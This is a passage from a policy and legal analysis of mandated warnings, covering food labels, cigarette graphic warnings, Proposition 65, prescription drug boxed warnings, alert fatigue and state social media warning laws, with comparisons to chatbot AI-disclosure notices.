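American courts might be less likely to uphold Chile's octagonal warning labels than New York's calorie counts. A calorie count leaves the diner to judge whether 930 calories is a lot, while a label shaped like a stop sign that reads "high in sugar" includes the government's judgment. A food company would argue that this judgment is an opinion. The government could reply that the label accurately reports that a product exceeds a published limit, and it would have a decent case if the limit had scientific support. But simplifying a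 label often means drawing a conclusion for the reader, which makes the label more useful but harder to defend as purely factual.

### Changes to the food itself

Labels can also change what people eat without changing what they choose, if manufacturers change their products. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (2019), by Siyi Shangguan and colleagues, combines 60 studies of menu labels, package labels and other nutrition information from 11 countries, and separates the effects on consumers from those on industry. Among consumers, labeling reduced calorie intake by 6.6 percent and fat intake by 10.6 percent, and increased vegetable consumption by 13.5 percent. The calorie reduction is much larger than Cochrane's estimate for calories selected, but close to its less certain estimate for calories eaten.

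Shangguan and colleagues found that labeling led producers to cut the trans fat in their products by 64.3 percent and the sodium by 8.9 percent, but they found no significant reduction in calories or saturated fat. The trans fat estimate rests on only three studies and the sodium estimate on four, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the drop in trans fat is far larger than any change in consumers' behavior.

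Trans fat was well suited to mandatory labeling because it came mostly from partially hydrogenated oils, which raise the risk of heart disease and which manufacturers could replace with other oils. The US Food and Drug Administration announced in 2003 that packaged foods would have to list trans fat from January 2006, which gave companies more than two years to change their recipes. Products with less than half a gram per serving could print "0 g". The agency later estimated that Americans' average intake fell from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to about 1 gram in 2012.

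After food labels began listing trans fat, even shoppers who had never heard of it and never read a label ate less of it. News coverage of the health risks, activists' lawsuits against food companies, and New York City's restrictions on trans fat in restaurants also contributed to the decline. Some trans fat remained, partly because companies could still claim that a cookie with 0.4 grams per serving had none. In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration decided to phase out partially hydrogenated oils, so labeling turned out to be a step toward a ban.

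Chile's thresholds gave companies a similar incentive. In 2016 a solid food needed a sugar octagon if it contained more than 22.5 grams of sugar per 100 grams, and by June 2019 the limit had fallen to 10 grams. The maker of a cereal with 24 grams could at first avoid the octagon by cutting about 2 grams, but would later have to cut 14. The maker of a candy with 60 grams had little reason to change the recipe. Marcela Reyes and colleagues (2020) found that the share of packaged products with at least one nutrient above the limits fell from 51 percent before the law to 44 percent in its first year. Barahona and colleagues found products clustering just below the thresholds, which is strong evidence that companies changed recipes to avoid the octagons.

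Companies can also meet a threshold in ways that do little for health. Some Chilean manufacturers replaced sugar with artificial sweeteners, which did not require a warning octagon. A threshold rewards producers for reducing whatever the government measures, so the government has to measure something that affects health.

Calorie counts give restaurants a weaker incentive, because a burger that drops from 670 to 640 calories still has a number beside it. Michael Essman and colleagues (2024) found that the average item on menus in England had about 9 fewer calories after labeling began. The average fell because chains dropped high-calorie dishes and added lighter ones, while dishes that stayed on the menu hardly changed.

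### What a chatbot notice shares with a food label

The larger effects tend to come from labels that give a simple signal, appear where people choose, and concern products with good substitutes. A threshold that producers can get under also seems to help. This pattern comes from a few policies, and no experiment has tested all four features together. Shangguan and colleagues found no consistent difference between label types or placements, which weakens the case for the first two features. The evidence for substitutes and thresholds is stronger because it includes changes companies made to their recipes.

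| Feature | Calorie count | Trans fat listing | Chilean octagon | "You are talking to an AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple signal | No, the diner must judge the number | Fairly, since zero is the goal | Yes | Yes |
| Appears at the point of choice | Yes | Yes, but often on the back | Yes | Yes, if it comes before the chat |
| Substitute available | Usually | Yes, other oils | Often | Only if the company offers one |
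| Threshold to get under | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the law |

A chatbot notice is simpler than any food label, and the EU's rule also requires it at the point of choice. Utah requires the notice only when a customer asks, and someone buying shoes may have already chosen a pair by then.

The lack of substitutes is a bigger problem. A diner put off by the turkey sandwich can order the steak from the same menu, but a customer who doesn't want to deal with the shoe shop's bot, Emma, has to carry on or leave unless the shop also offers a person. If a legislature wants customers to be able to act on the notice, requiring a button that connects them to a human might help more than requiring a larger notice.

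If a law requires a notice from every bot, the shop can avoid the notice only by replacing Emma with people. Maine and the EU require no notice from an obvious bot, so a shop there could avoid it by changing Emma. Turning Emma into a cartoon shoe, for example, would be a kind of reformulation, and it would inform even customers who never read notices.

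## Warnings on cigarettes, chemicals and medicines

Congress first required a risk warning on cigarette packs in 1965. Today's packs carry wording from 1984, usually in small type on the side, covering about 5 percent of the surface. In 2009 Congress ordered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to replace it with nine new statements and color pictures. The new warnings would fill the top half of the front and back of every pack and at least 20 percent of every advertisement.

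### Two sets of cigarette pictures

The FDA chose its first pictures for cigarette warnings in 2011, after testing candidates online with 18,000 people. It asked, among other things, whether the pictures made viewers feel "depressed," "discouraged" or "afraid." Five tobacco companies sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for them 2–1 in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012).

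The majority refused to apply Zauderer review, partly because it didn't consider the pictures purely factual. It said that the pictures of a crying woman and a man in an "I QUIT" T-shirt conveyed nothing about health, and that viewers might take the picture of a man smoking through a hole in his throat to mean that such surgery is a common result of smoking.

Applying the Central Hudson test, the judges found not "a shred of evidence" that the pictures would reduce smoking, which was the FDA's stated purpose. Studies in Canada and Australia showed that similar warnings made smokers think about quitting, but did not show that the warnings lowered smoking rates. Canada's smoking rate had dropped from 24 percent the year before its warnings to 21 percent in 2002, but Canada had also raised cigarette taxes and restricted smoking in public. The FDA itself estimated that its pictures would lower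 the American smoking rate by 0.088 percentage points, or about 210,000 smokers among roughly 240 million adults, but conceded that it could not distinguish the effect from zero.

The FDA also claimed an interest in communicating health risks effectively, whether or not this changed smokers' behavior. The majority called this too vague to count as a separate interest. Judge Rogers, dissenting, thought informing smokers was a valid purpose in itself, especially after the industry's decades of deception. She would have upheld the pictures, but not the quitting hotline number that appeared with them.

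When the FDA tried again in 2020, it replaced the pictures with a medical illustrator's realistic images of what the FDA's *Cigarette Labeling and Health Warning Requirements* calls "lesser-known, but serious health risks", including cataracts and bladder cancer. The agency now said the rule was meant to help the public understand the risks, not to get people to quit.

In *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2024), the Fifth Circuit applied Zauderer review and upheld the FDA's illustrated cigarette warnings against a First Amendment challenge. The judges held that a warning can be frightening and still factual, and that viewers interpret each picture with the help of its caption. The warnings only had to be reasonably related to public understanding, and the FDA had evidence that people overlooked the old text warnings. The companies objected to the size of the new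 ones, but they would still control half of each pack and 80 percent of each advertisement. The Ninth Circuit had blocked San Francisco's soda warning for covering 20 percent of an advertisement, so a government with good evidence that a small warning fails can apparently require a much larger one.

The Fifth Circuit noticed a tension between two of the tobacco companies' arguments, that the warnings were too emotional to be factual and that the FDA had not shown they would work. The FDA avoided the hardest part of the dispute because it no longer claimed that the pictures would reduce smoking.

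### Why American packs still have no pictures

The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling on November 25, 2024, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*. The companies then challenged the rule on other grounds. Congress had listed nine warnings, but the FDA required eleven, most of which it had written itself. In *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), decided on August 18, the Fifth Circuit kept the rule on hold because the agency probably had no authority to add to the list.

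A federal judge in Georgia had already thrown out the rule in 2025 because the FDA failed to disclose important data when it asked for public comments. That decision is on appeal. The obstacles to the pictures Congress ordered in 2009 are no longer about free speech. Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) reports that no pictures are currently required and that none are likely to be for the foreseeable future. Even after a valid rule is issued, companies would have 15 months to comply.

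### Whether the pictures make smokers quit

The D.C. Circuit had complained that nobody measured actual quitting. Noel Brewer and colleagues measured it in a trial published in 2016. They recruited 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina and labeled their cigarette packs for four weeks. Half the smokers got pictorial warnings on the front and back, and the other half got text warnings on the side. In the pictorial group, 40 percent tried to quit during the trial, compared with 34 percent in the text group. At the end, 5.7 percent of the pictorial group and 3.8 percent of the text group had not smoked for at least a week.

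For every 1,000 smokers, the pictures led to about 60 more attempts to quit and 19 more people who stopped for a week. Many of those 19 probably started again, since most attempts fail. The result is still much better evidence than the FDA had in 2012, because random assignment rules out taxes and smoking bans as explanations.

Brewer and colleagues reported in a later analysis that the pictures barely changed what smokers believed about the risks. Smokers did pay more attention to the warnings, feel worse when they saw them, and talk about them more with other people. This is a problem for the FDA's legal strategy, because the trial supports the purpose the agency gave up, reducing smoking, better than the one it adopted, informing the public. In the agency's own tests, however, its newer warnings did teach people things they hadn't known, probably because fewer smokers have heard about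 cataracts than about lung cancer.

David Strong and colleagues (2021) ran a longer trial with 357 smokers in San Diego. For three months, participants received their cigarettes in packs with graphic warnings, blank packs or ordinary American packs. Smokers given the graphic packs had a lower opinion of their cigarettes and thought more about quitting, but they did not quit more often or smoke less.

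The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Each group in San Diego had about 120 people. If the quit rates had matched those in the earlier trial, about seven people would have quit with graphic packs and five with ordinary ones, a difference too small for a study of this size to detect. The San Diego trial makes a large effect unlikely. It also shows, as the D.C. Circuit suspected, that smokers can think more about quitting without quitting.

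National estimates vary widely. Jidong Huang, Frank Chaloupka and Geoffrey Fong (2014) reworked the FDA's analysis of Canada and concluded that picture warnings had cut smoking there by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, at least 30 times the agency's estimate for the United States. Their figure depends on how well a statistical model separates the effect of the warnings from other differences between the two countries, so the trials are more reliable evidence.

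### How Proposition 65 works

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. The state publishes a list of chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer or reproductive toxicity," which now has roughly 900 entries. A business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable warning" before it knowingly exposes anyone in California to a listed chemical. For carcinogens, the business is exempt if it can prove that a lifetime of exposure at the level in question would cause no more than one cancer per 100,000 people.

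Private citizens can sue to enforce the law and keep a quarter of the penalties, which run up to $2,500 a day for each violation. If the shoe shop sells a boot whose glue may contain a listed chemical and goes 30 days without a warning, it risks $75,000 in penalties. Testing the glue and hiring an expert to calculate the cancer risk costs thousands of dollars. A sticker with the state's standard wording costs almost nothing and protects the shop from private suits over that wording, so the shop will put one on the boot whether or not the glue is dangerous.

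Shoppers learn little from any one Proposition 65 warning because the standard text is the same whether the risk is just above one in 100,000 or a thousand times higher. The short version didn't have to name a chemical until California changed the rule in 2025, though businesses may use the old version until 2028.

### True sentences about glyphosate and cell phones

In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans." California law automatically required the state to add it to its list of carcinogens, although state scientists had twice found it unlikely to cause cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency and regulators in the European Union, Canada and Japan also disagreed with the international agency. They disagree partly because the international agency assesses hazard, or whether a substance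 could cause cancer at some dose, while most regulators also assess risk, or how likely it is to cause cancer at the doses people encounter.

Farm groups and Monsanto, Roundup's manufacturer, sued, and the state repeatedly proposed milder wording. Its final version dropped the claim that glyphosate was "known" to cause cancer and reported both the international classification and the Environmental Protection Agency's contrary finding. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), a Ninth Circuit panel rejected every version, 2–1.

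The standard warning was literally true but misleading because, as Judge Rakoff later noted in the New York pricing case, it used "known" in a legal sense that shoppers would miss. The final version avoided the word. The majority accepted that each of its sentences might be accurate but still found that its overall message was that glyphosate is unsafe. The warning mentioned "risk" when no agency had found one, and its vague reference to "other authorities" understated how many disagreed. The message was also controversial because it favored one side of an unresolved scientific debate.

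The majority therefore applied the Central Hudson test. It held that warning people about a danger that few scientists recognize does not directly advance public health, and that California could publicize its view on its own website or in advertisements.

Judge Schroeder, dissenting, would have sent the final wording back to the trial judge. She objected that her colleagues had judged its general impression instead of its content. The majority's reasoning is strong for the word "known" but weaker for the final wording, which told readers plainly that the American regulator disagreed. If that statement isn't enough, it is hard to imagine any warning about a disputed hazard qualifying for Zauderer review in the Ninth Circuit. Critics also worried that companies would manufacture scientific disputes to escape warnings. The majority took that concern seriously but saw no sign that anyone had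 done so here.

The same court had treated Berkeley more favorably when the city required phone shops to give customers a notice about radio-frequency radiation. The notice told them that the federal government sets exposure guidelines, that they might exceed these by carrying a phone in a pocket or bra, and that the manual explained safe use. In *CTIA* (2019), the Ninth Circuit found each sentence of the notice true. It also found the burden slight, because a single poster or a small handout was enough and shops could add their own comments.

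Judge Friedland, dissenting, read the notice as a whole and thought customers would conclude that carrying a phone in a pocket was dangerous, because the notice began and ended with safety. Berkeley had no evidence of that danger. Federal regulators had set the exposure limit about 50 times below the level at which they had seen harm in laboratory animals, and they considered some exposure above that limit to be safe. She added that too many warnings about minor risks make people distrust warnings in general.

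Her approach looks much like the one the court used four years later against California's cancer warning for glyphosate. The judges in that case distinguished Berkeley's notice because federal rules already required phone manufacturers to put the same information in their manuals, whereas the federal regulator considered the glyphosate warning false. So a state warning is much safer in court if it repeats what a federal agency has already said. But the overlap with federal rules hurt Berkeley in 2020, when a trial judge struck down the ordinance because it conflicted with the federal regulators' view of phone safety, a ground unrelated to the First Amendment.

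### Products changed to avoid a Proposition 65 warning

The best evidence for Proposition 65 comes from companies that changed their products. Jennifer Ohayon and colleagues (2025) interviewed managers at 32 manufacturers and retailers, and 78 percent said the law had led them to reformulate. Companies that agree to an interview about toxic chemicals may be unusually careful, so the true share is probably lower. But companies have clear reasons to reformulate, because many sell one version of a product nationwide and don't want the word "cancer" on it, and a lawsuit is expensive even if they win.

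Kristin Knox and colleagues (2024) looked for effects of California's warning law in blood and urine samples that the federal government collects from Americans. Levels of many listed chemicals had fallen, both in California and elsewhere. Federal rules and consumer campaigns targeted some of the same chemicals, so the decline can't all be credited to the law. After California listed bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, its level fell, but the level of a close substitute that may be no safer rose.

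This kind of success depends on producers believing that a warning would reduce their sales or that omitting it would bring a lawsuit. If shoppers stop caring about the warning because it is everywhere, producers have less reason to fear losing sales, and the law relies more on the plaintiffs' lawyers whom businesses complain about.

### Why a boxed warning addresses the doctor

The FDA's strongest warning for a prescription drug is the boxed warning, named for its black border. It appears at the top of the prescribing information, a long technical document written for health professionals. It usually isn't on the pharmacy bottle. For some drugs, patients get a leaflet in plainer language.

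Most state courts follow the "learned intermediary" rule, under which a drug company generally meets its duty to warn about a prescription drug by warning the doctor. It makes sense to warn the doctor, who decides whether to prescribe the drug and can consider its danger in light of a particular patient's illness and other medicines. A single doctor who learns of a risk may protect hundreds of patients who never read the warning. The rule also gives the company a reason to want the warning, since a warning helps it defend against lawsuits from injured patients.

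No drug company appears to have overturned a boxed warning on First Amendment grounds. These warnings fit well among the long-accepted health and safety warnings that the Supreme Court said in NIFLA it was not questioning. Companies also have good reasons not to sue the FDA, since they depend on it to approve their products. After the glyphosate ruling, a company might be more willing to challenge a warning when scientists disagree about a drug's danger, but it would have to dispute the FDA's own reading of the clinical trials, whereas in the glyphosate case the federal regulator, the EPA, disagreed with California.

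### The antidepressant warnings

In October 2003 the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people, and a year later it ordered a boxed warning covering children and adolescents. The agency had pooled 24 short trials with about 4,400 young patients. About 4 percent of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2 percent on placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The warning advised doctors to watch patients closely but did not tell them to stop prescribing.

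Christine Lu and colleagues (2014) studied what followed in 11 American health plans. The table compares the second year after the warnings with the trend beforehand:

| Age group | Covered by the 2004 warning? | Antidepressant use | Poisonings with psychiatric drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 17 | Yes | −31% | +22% |
| 18 to 29 | No | −24% | +34% |
| 30 to 64 | No | −15% | No clear change |

Prescribing fell sharply even among adults whom the warning did not mention. Lu and colleagues treated the poisonings as a sign of suicide attempts and suggested that untreated depression had caused the increase. They found no clear change in suicide deaths in any group.

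Catherine Barber, Deborah Azrael and Matthew Miller replied in 2014 that the poisoning figures were a poor measure of suicide attempts. The hospital code used for those figures includes accidental overdoses and misses attempts by other means, and other national data showed no rise in attempts. This serious objection casts doubt on the claimed harm, but not on the fall in prescribing.

In 2024 Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the research and kept the 11 of 34 studies they considered well designed. They found that the warnings had not increased the monitoring the FDA wanted. Visits for depression, diagnoses and treatment all declined, while poisonings and suicide deaths rose. The agreement across different sources is persuasive for care and prescribing but less so for deaths, because many things affect national suicide rates and there was no comparable country without the warning.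 Soumerai and Lu worked on both the review and the 2014 study, so the review was not an independent check.

Doctors could have followed the FDA's advice without prescribing less. Elaine Morrato and colleagues (2008) found that fewer than 5 percent of young patients got the full schedule of follow-up contacts the FDA recommended, and that the first warning made little difference. Many clinics don't have time for weekly appointments. Not prescribing avoids the need for them and removes the fear of being blamed for a suicide.

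Whether doctors overreacted depends on how the benefits of antidepressants compare with the risks. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues (2007) combined 27 trials in young people and estimated that doctors would have to treat about 10 patients with depression for one more to improve, and more than 100 for one more to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. On those figures, a large drop in treatment is likely to have hurt more young people than it helped, unless most of those who went untreated were poor candidates for the drugs. In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to patients up to age 24 and added that depression itself raises the risk of suicide. If the original warning had included this, doctors would have had a reason to treat patients carefully rather than withhold treatment.

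### Warnings that prescribers follow, stretch or ignore

Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues (2012) reviewed 49 studies of FDA risk communications covering 16 drugs or classes of drugs. Warnings recommending more monitoring usually reduced use of the drug, while monitoring itself rose only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often affected others. Doctors changed prescriptions more for new patients than for existing ones. About a third of the studies concerned antidepressants, so the warnings on those drugs heavily influence the overall findings.

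Warnings can also have almost no effect. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who had certain conditions or took certain other medicines. In 1998 the FDA strengthened the drug's boxed warning, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors across the country. Walter Smalley and colleagues (2000) compared use of the drug at three sites in the years before and after. The share of users who should not have been taking it fell from 26 to 24 percent at one site, 30 to 28 at another, and 60 to 58 at the third. The drug left the general American market in 2000.

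To follow the cisapride warning, doctors had to remember a list of conditions and drug combinations and check each patient against it. After newspapers and television repeated the antidepressant warning, it became a simple, easily remembered idea, that these pills might make children suicidal. Both doctors and parents acted on it. This simple message reached many more people than the detailed cisapride warning, but it left out the original advice about monitoring.

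Warnings about aspirin had a better outcome. In the early 1980s researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Officials alerted doctors and the public, and from 1986 aspirin bottles had to carry a warning. Ermias Belay and colleagues (1999) reported that cases fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year from 1987. Much of the drop came before the label was required, so doctors, pharmacists and journalists probably contributed more to it than the label did. Parents could also easily give acetaminophen instead, whereas a teenager who goes without antidepressants may go without any treatment.

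Chatbot users have no prescriber, so a warning goes straight to someone who may be young or unwell, and nobody with medical training adjusts it to their circumstances. Journalists and parents can still pass it on, but the antidepressant case shows how much may get lost when they do.

### Overridden alerts as a measure of warning fatigue

Clinical software tries to solve the cisapride problem by alerting doctors when they order a drug that may interact with another. The doctor can then cancel the order or override the alert. Because the software records each choice, hospitals have unusually good data on how often people dismiss warnings. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the early research and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts.

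Doctors have good reason to override some medication alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts in outpatient care and found that doctors overrode 53 percent. Reviewers judged about 53 percent of a sample of those overrides to be appropriate, for instance because the patient had already taken the drug safely. So out of 100 alerts, doctors heeded about 47, rightly dismissed 28 and wrongly dismissed 25. A high override rate therefore overstates warning fatigue, because some overrides are reasonable responses to unnecessary alerts. The reviewers approved 92 percent of the overrides of allergy alerts but only 12 percent of those about patients' kidney function, where a mistake can be dangerous.

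Warnings become less effective when they are repeated. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit made them about 30 percent less likely to accept one. If the effect compounds, three extra reminders reduce the likelihood by about two-thirds. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. Their overall workload mattered much less, which suggests that they rejected reminders more because the alerts were uninformative than because they were tired.

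One remedy is to interrupt people less often. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One sorted its alerts by severity, and the other displayed them all alike. Doctors accepted 29 percent of the interrupting alerts at the first hospital and 10 percent at the second. For the most dangerous combinations, compliance was 34 percent at the second hospital and 100 percent at the first, where the software blocked the order. The 100 percent figure is therefore evidence for a ban rather than a warning. The difference among the less severe alerts is better evidence that people pay more attention to warnings when they see fewer pointless ones.

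Ordinary computer users behave similarly. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) analyzed more than 25 million security warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked through no more than about a quarter of warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites, but 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates. Design explains some of the gap, since Firefox users clicked through only a third of their certificate warnings. Certificate warnings are also usually false alarms, often caused by a site owner's mistake, and people who click through them rarely notice any harm.

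## Mental-health warnings on social media

In 2023 Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, warned that social media could harm young people's mental health, and in 2024 he called for labels like those on cigarettes. Congress has not required them, but several states have. NetChoice has sued over the laws of Colorado, Minnesota, California and New York. Only the Colorado case appears to have produced a First Amendment ruling so far.

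### What Colorado wanted minors to see

Colorado's HB 24-1136, passed in 2024, covers social media platforms with more than 100,000 active users in the state. These platforms must give users under 18 information about their own social media use that helps them understand how it affects the developing brain and their health. The information must be based on peer-reviewed articles or on material that the state's education department collects for schools.

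A platform can either design its own way of doing this, guided by standards that Colorado had not yet published when the case reached a judge, or show a pop-up or full-screen notice to users who say they are under 18. The notice must appear once they have spent an hour on the platform within 24 hours, or when they use it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and must reappear at least every 30 minutes. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers averaged 4.8 hours a day on social media. A teenager who spent all that time on one platform in the daytime would see at least eight notices. Each affected user counts as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $20,000.

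### Why the judge blocked it

Judge William Martínez blocked the requirement on November 6, 2025, eight weeks before it was due to take effect. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) shows that the result depended on whether the notice was commercial speech. Colorado argued that it was, because the whole relationship between a platform and its users is commercial. In the state's view, users exchange their attention and data for access, and the company turns them into advertising revenue.

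Martínez answered that a court should examine the required notice, not what the platform usually says. The notice made companies give opinions on how social media affects minors' health, which he considered a matter of social, political and scientific concern. He also applied the three factors from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), which courts use in close cases to decide whether speech is commercial. The notice was not an advertisement, it concerned social media in general rather than a particular product, and platforms had no economic motive to give it because it would probably drive users away.

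The argument from motive is too broad. It would mean that cigarette warnings are not commercial speech either, because no seller profits from warning customers off. The judge's point about opinions is stronger, because Colorado left each company to decide what the research shows and how to say it.

Martínez added that Colorado would lose even if the platforms' usual speech were the relevant speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said platforms engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. Martínez compared a feed to a newspaper's editorial page, which does not become commercial speech just because the newspaper is sold for profit.

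Colorado's best precedent was *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2024), in which the Fifth Circuit treated Texas's required health warnings on pornographic websites as commercial speech. It likened the sites' landing pages to the entrance of a strip club. Martínez replied that those sites mainly sold pornography, whereas social media companies curate a feed for each user, and nothing suggested that curation was just an add-on to their business. The precedent would have been of limited use to Colorado anyway, because the Fifth Circuit went on to find the Texas warnings too controversial for Zauderer review, held that they also failed the Central Hudson test, and left them blocked. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling in the case addressed only age verification.

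Because Martínez found that the notice was not commercial speech, he could not apply Zauderer review and did not need to decide whether the notice was factual or uncontroversial. He applied strict scrutiny instead. He accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in telling young people about the risks of excessive use. But the state could have offered platforms incentives to give notices voluntarily, or informed minors itself, as it was already doing through the material for schools. Colorado argued that a lesson cannot replace a notice shown while minors are using a platform. Martínez found that the state had offered no evidence for this, and he doubted that a small gain in effectiveness would satisfy strict scrutiny.

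### The appeal and the 43 states

Colorado has narrowed its case on appeal. In *Appellant's Reply Brief*, Weiser, Baumann and Towery (2026) do not argue that the law would survive strict scrutiny, so they have to persuade the Tenth Circuit that the notice is commercial speech. They argue that a warning about time spent on an app does not interfere with the posts, just as a warning that a newspaper's paper catches fire in the sun would not interfere with its editorials. On this view, the notice differs from the content labels for video games that courts have struck down.

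The comparison works well for lost sleep, which a teenager can suffer whatever is on the screen. It works less well for harms that come from what people see. Minnesota's attorney general, whose state defends a similar law, has pointed to bullying, posts about self-harm and images that make girls compare their bodies with others'.

Weiser and colleagues also offer a sample notice for YouTube that reads "Time for a break?" and adds that, according to research, sleep can improve mental and physical health. YouTube could hardly call this controversial, and it already shows bedtime reminders by default to users it knows are under 18. But the notice is easy to defend because it doesn't mention social media and so omits almost everything the legislature wanted minors to learn.

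In August 2026 a federal judge in California gave Colorado some support on the question of curation by refusing to block California's limits on personalized feeds for minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that the judge regarded such feeds as a "mirror" of users' own interests and not as free speech. If the Tenth Circuit agreed, the newspaper comparison would be much weaker, but Martínez's main ground, that the notice itself is not commercial, would remain.

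Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia support Colorado. Purser, Middleton and Gillespie (2026) argue in *Brief for Amici Curiae State of Utah, 42 Other States* that protecting children from social media is a compelling interest under any test. They compare push notifications, autoplay and endless scrolling to the features that keep gamblers in a casino. But Martínez had already assumed that the interest was compelling, and their argument does not address whether milder measures would be enough. The Tenth Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of December 2026.

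### Minnesota, California and New York

| State | Who sees the warning | Who wrote it | When it appears | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Account holders of every age | State health department | Every time they open the platform | In force since July 2026, but the state agreed not to enforce it yet |
| California (AB 56) | Users, unless the platform reasonably determines they are over 17 | Legislature | On first use each day, after three hours, then hourly | Due to take effect in January 2027; suit pending |
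| New York (S4505) | Young users, according to the governor's office | State officials | On first use of an addictive feature, then periodically | Not yet in effect; suit pending |

Minnesota's warning opens with "THE STATE OF MINNESOTA REQUIRES THIS MESSAGE". It then says that "some studies have shown" a link between too much social media use and symptoms such as anxiety and depression, as well as harm to diet, sleep and body image. It ends with a crisis line number. Users must acknowledge the warning before they can continue, and they cannot turn it off.

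The current warning text is the state's second attempt. According to NetChoice's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the health department's February 2026 guidelines contained four pages of warnings, on topics including algorithms and infinite scrolling, and did not make clear which ones a platform had to use. The department replaced the guidelines in June, after NetChoice sued. The trade group objects that the new text does not identify the studies, give the strength of the link or define "too much", and that a 70-year-old professor would have to click through the same warning a thousand times.

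*Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) treats each sign-in as a new transaction, in which the user gets access and the platform gets data and a chance to show ads. It relies on the Fourth Circuit's 2024 decision upholding a Maryland county's rule that gun shops hand out pamphlets on suicide prevention. That is a better precedent for the states than the pornography case, since the pamphlets also covered mental health and the county won. But unlike a customer buying something at a gun shop, someone opening Instagram may only want to read a message from a friend.

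The attorney general told MPR News that his office would hold off on enforcement to give the judge time to rule on its motion to dismiss (*Pop-up warnings on social media?*, 2026). The state was still pressing that motion in mid-August (MediaPost, *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate*, 2026), and the judge does not appear to have ruled since.

California attributes its warning to the Surgeon General. MediaPost's *Gavin Newsom Signs Bill Requiring Social Media Warning Labels* reproduces the text, which says that social media may benefit some young users but is "associated with significant mental health harms" and "has not been proven safe". California's display is the most intrusive of the four. The first warning of the day must fill at least a quarter of the screen for ten seconds unless the user closes it. After three hours of use, the warning must fill at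 least three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds, and the user cannot skip it.

NetChoice sued in October 2026. California will argue that it is only repeating a federal official's statement. Calvert (2026), in *The Right Not to Speak*, considers such warnings subjective and expects states to waste public money defending them. The Ninth Circuit is also a difficult court for California. It rejected the state's glyphosate warning because scientists disagreed. A warning that covers three-quarters of a screen is far larger than San Francisco's soda warning, which would have covered a fifth of an advertisement.

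New York's law concerns features such as autoplay and infinite scrolling. NetChoice sued on November 13, arguing that the law blocks protected speech by making users view warnings about mental health (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*). The complaint relies on the Colorado injunction (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). That injunction does not bind a New York judge, and the Second Circuit has been more willing than most courts to apply Zauderer review. In 2025 it treated a requirement for social networks to disclose their moderation policies as a regulation of commercial speech. New York probably has the best chance in court of the four states if its officials word the warnings cautiously.

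### The evidence that social media does harm

The most widely quoted figure, from the Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, is that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on social media face double the risk of poor mental health, including symptoms of depression and anxiety. This is a correlation, so it could also reflect unhappy teenagers spending more time on social media.

Experiments are better evidence of cause. Purser and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which college students who limited their use to 30 minutes a day for three weeks became less lonely and depressed. In another study, young people with emotional distress felt better about their appearance after cutting down to an hour a day. The brief also cites a review of 32 randomized trials that found consistent improvements when people used social media less. But Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments in 2024 and found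 no reliable effect on mental health. Most such trials last a few weeks, and participants know they have cut down and may expect to feel better. Most also study adults or college students, so they provide little evidence about 13-year-olds.

The companies' own records make it harder for them to dismiss the concern. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites a 2019 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. It also cites two jury verdicts from March 2026: a $375 million penalty against Meta for misleading the public about safety, and a $6 million award to a woman who had become addicted to Meta's and Google's platforms as a child. The second verdict concerned one woman, so it doesn't measure the average effect on teenagers.

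On this evidence, Minnesota's wording, "some studies have shown", is accurate and California's, "associated with", is defensible, but a warning that social media causes depression would overstate the evidence.

### The evidence that a warning would help

Participants in those trials used social media less because they were required or paid to. None of the trials tested a warning, so a state would still have to show that a notice has the same result.

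The closest test of Colorado's design comes from TikTok, which prompts teenagers after an hour of use and lets them continue by entering a passcode. Internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, which journalists reported in 2024, show that the tool lowered teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The prompt contained no health information, so a health warning might reduce use more. Still, the 1.5-minute drop is much smaller than the reductions in the trials that the states cite.

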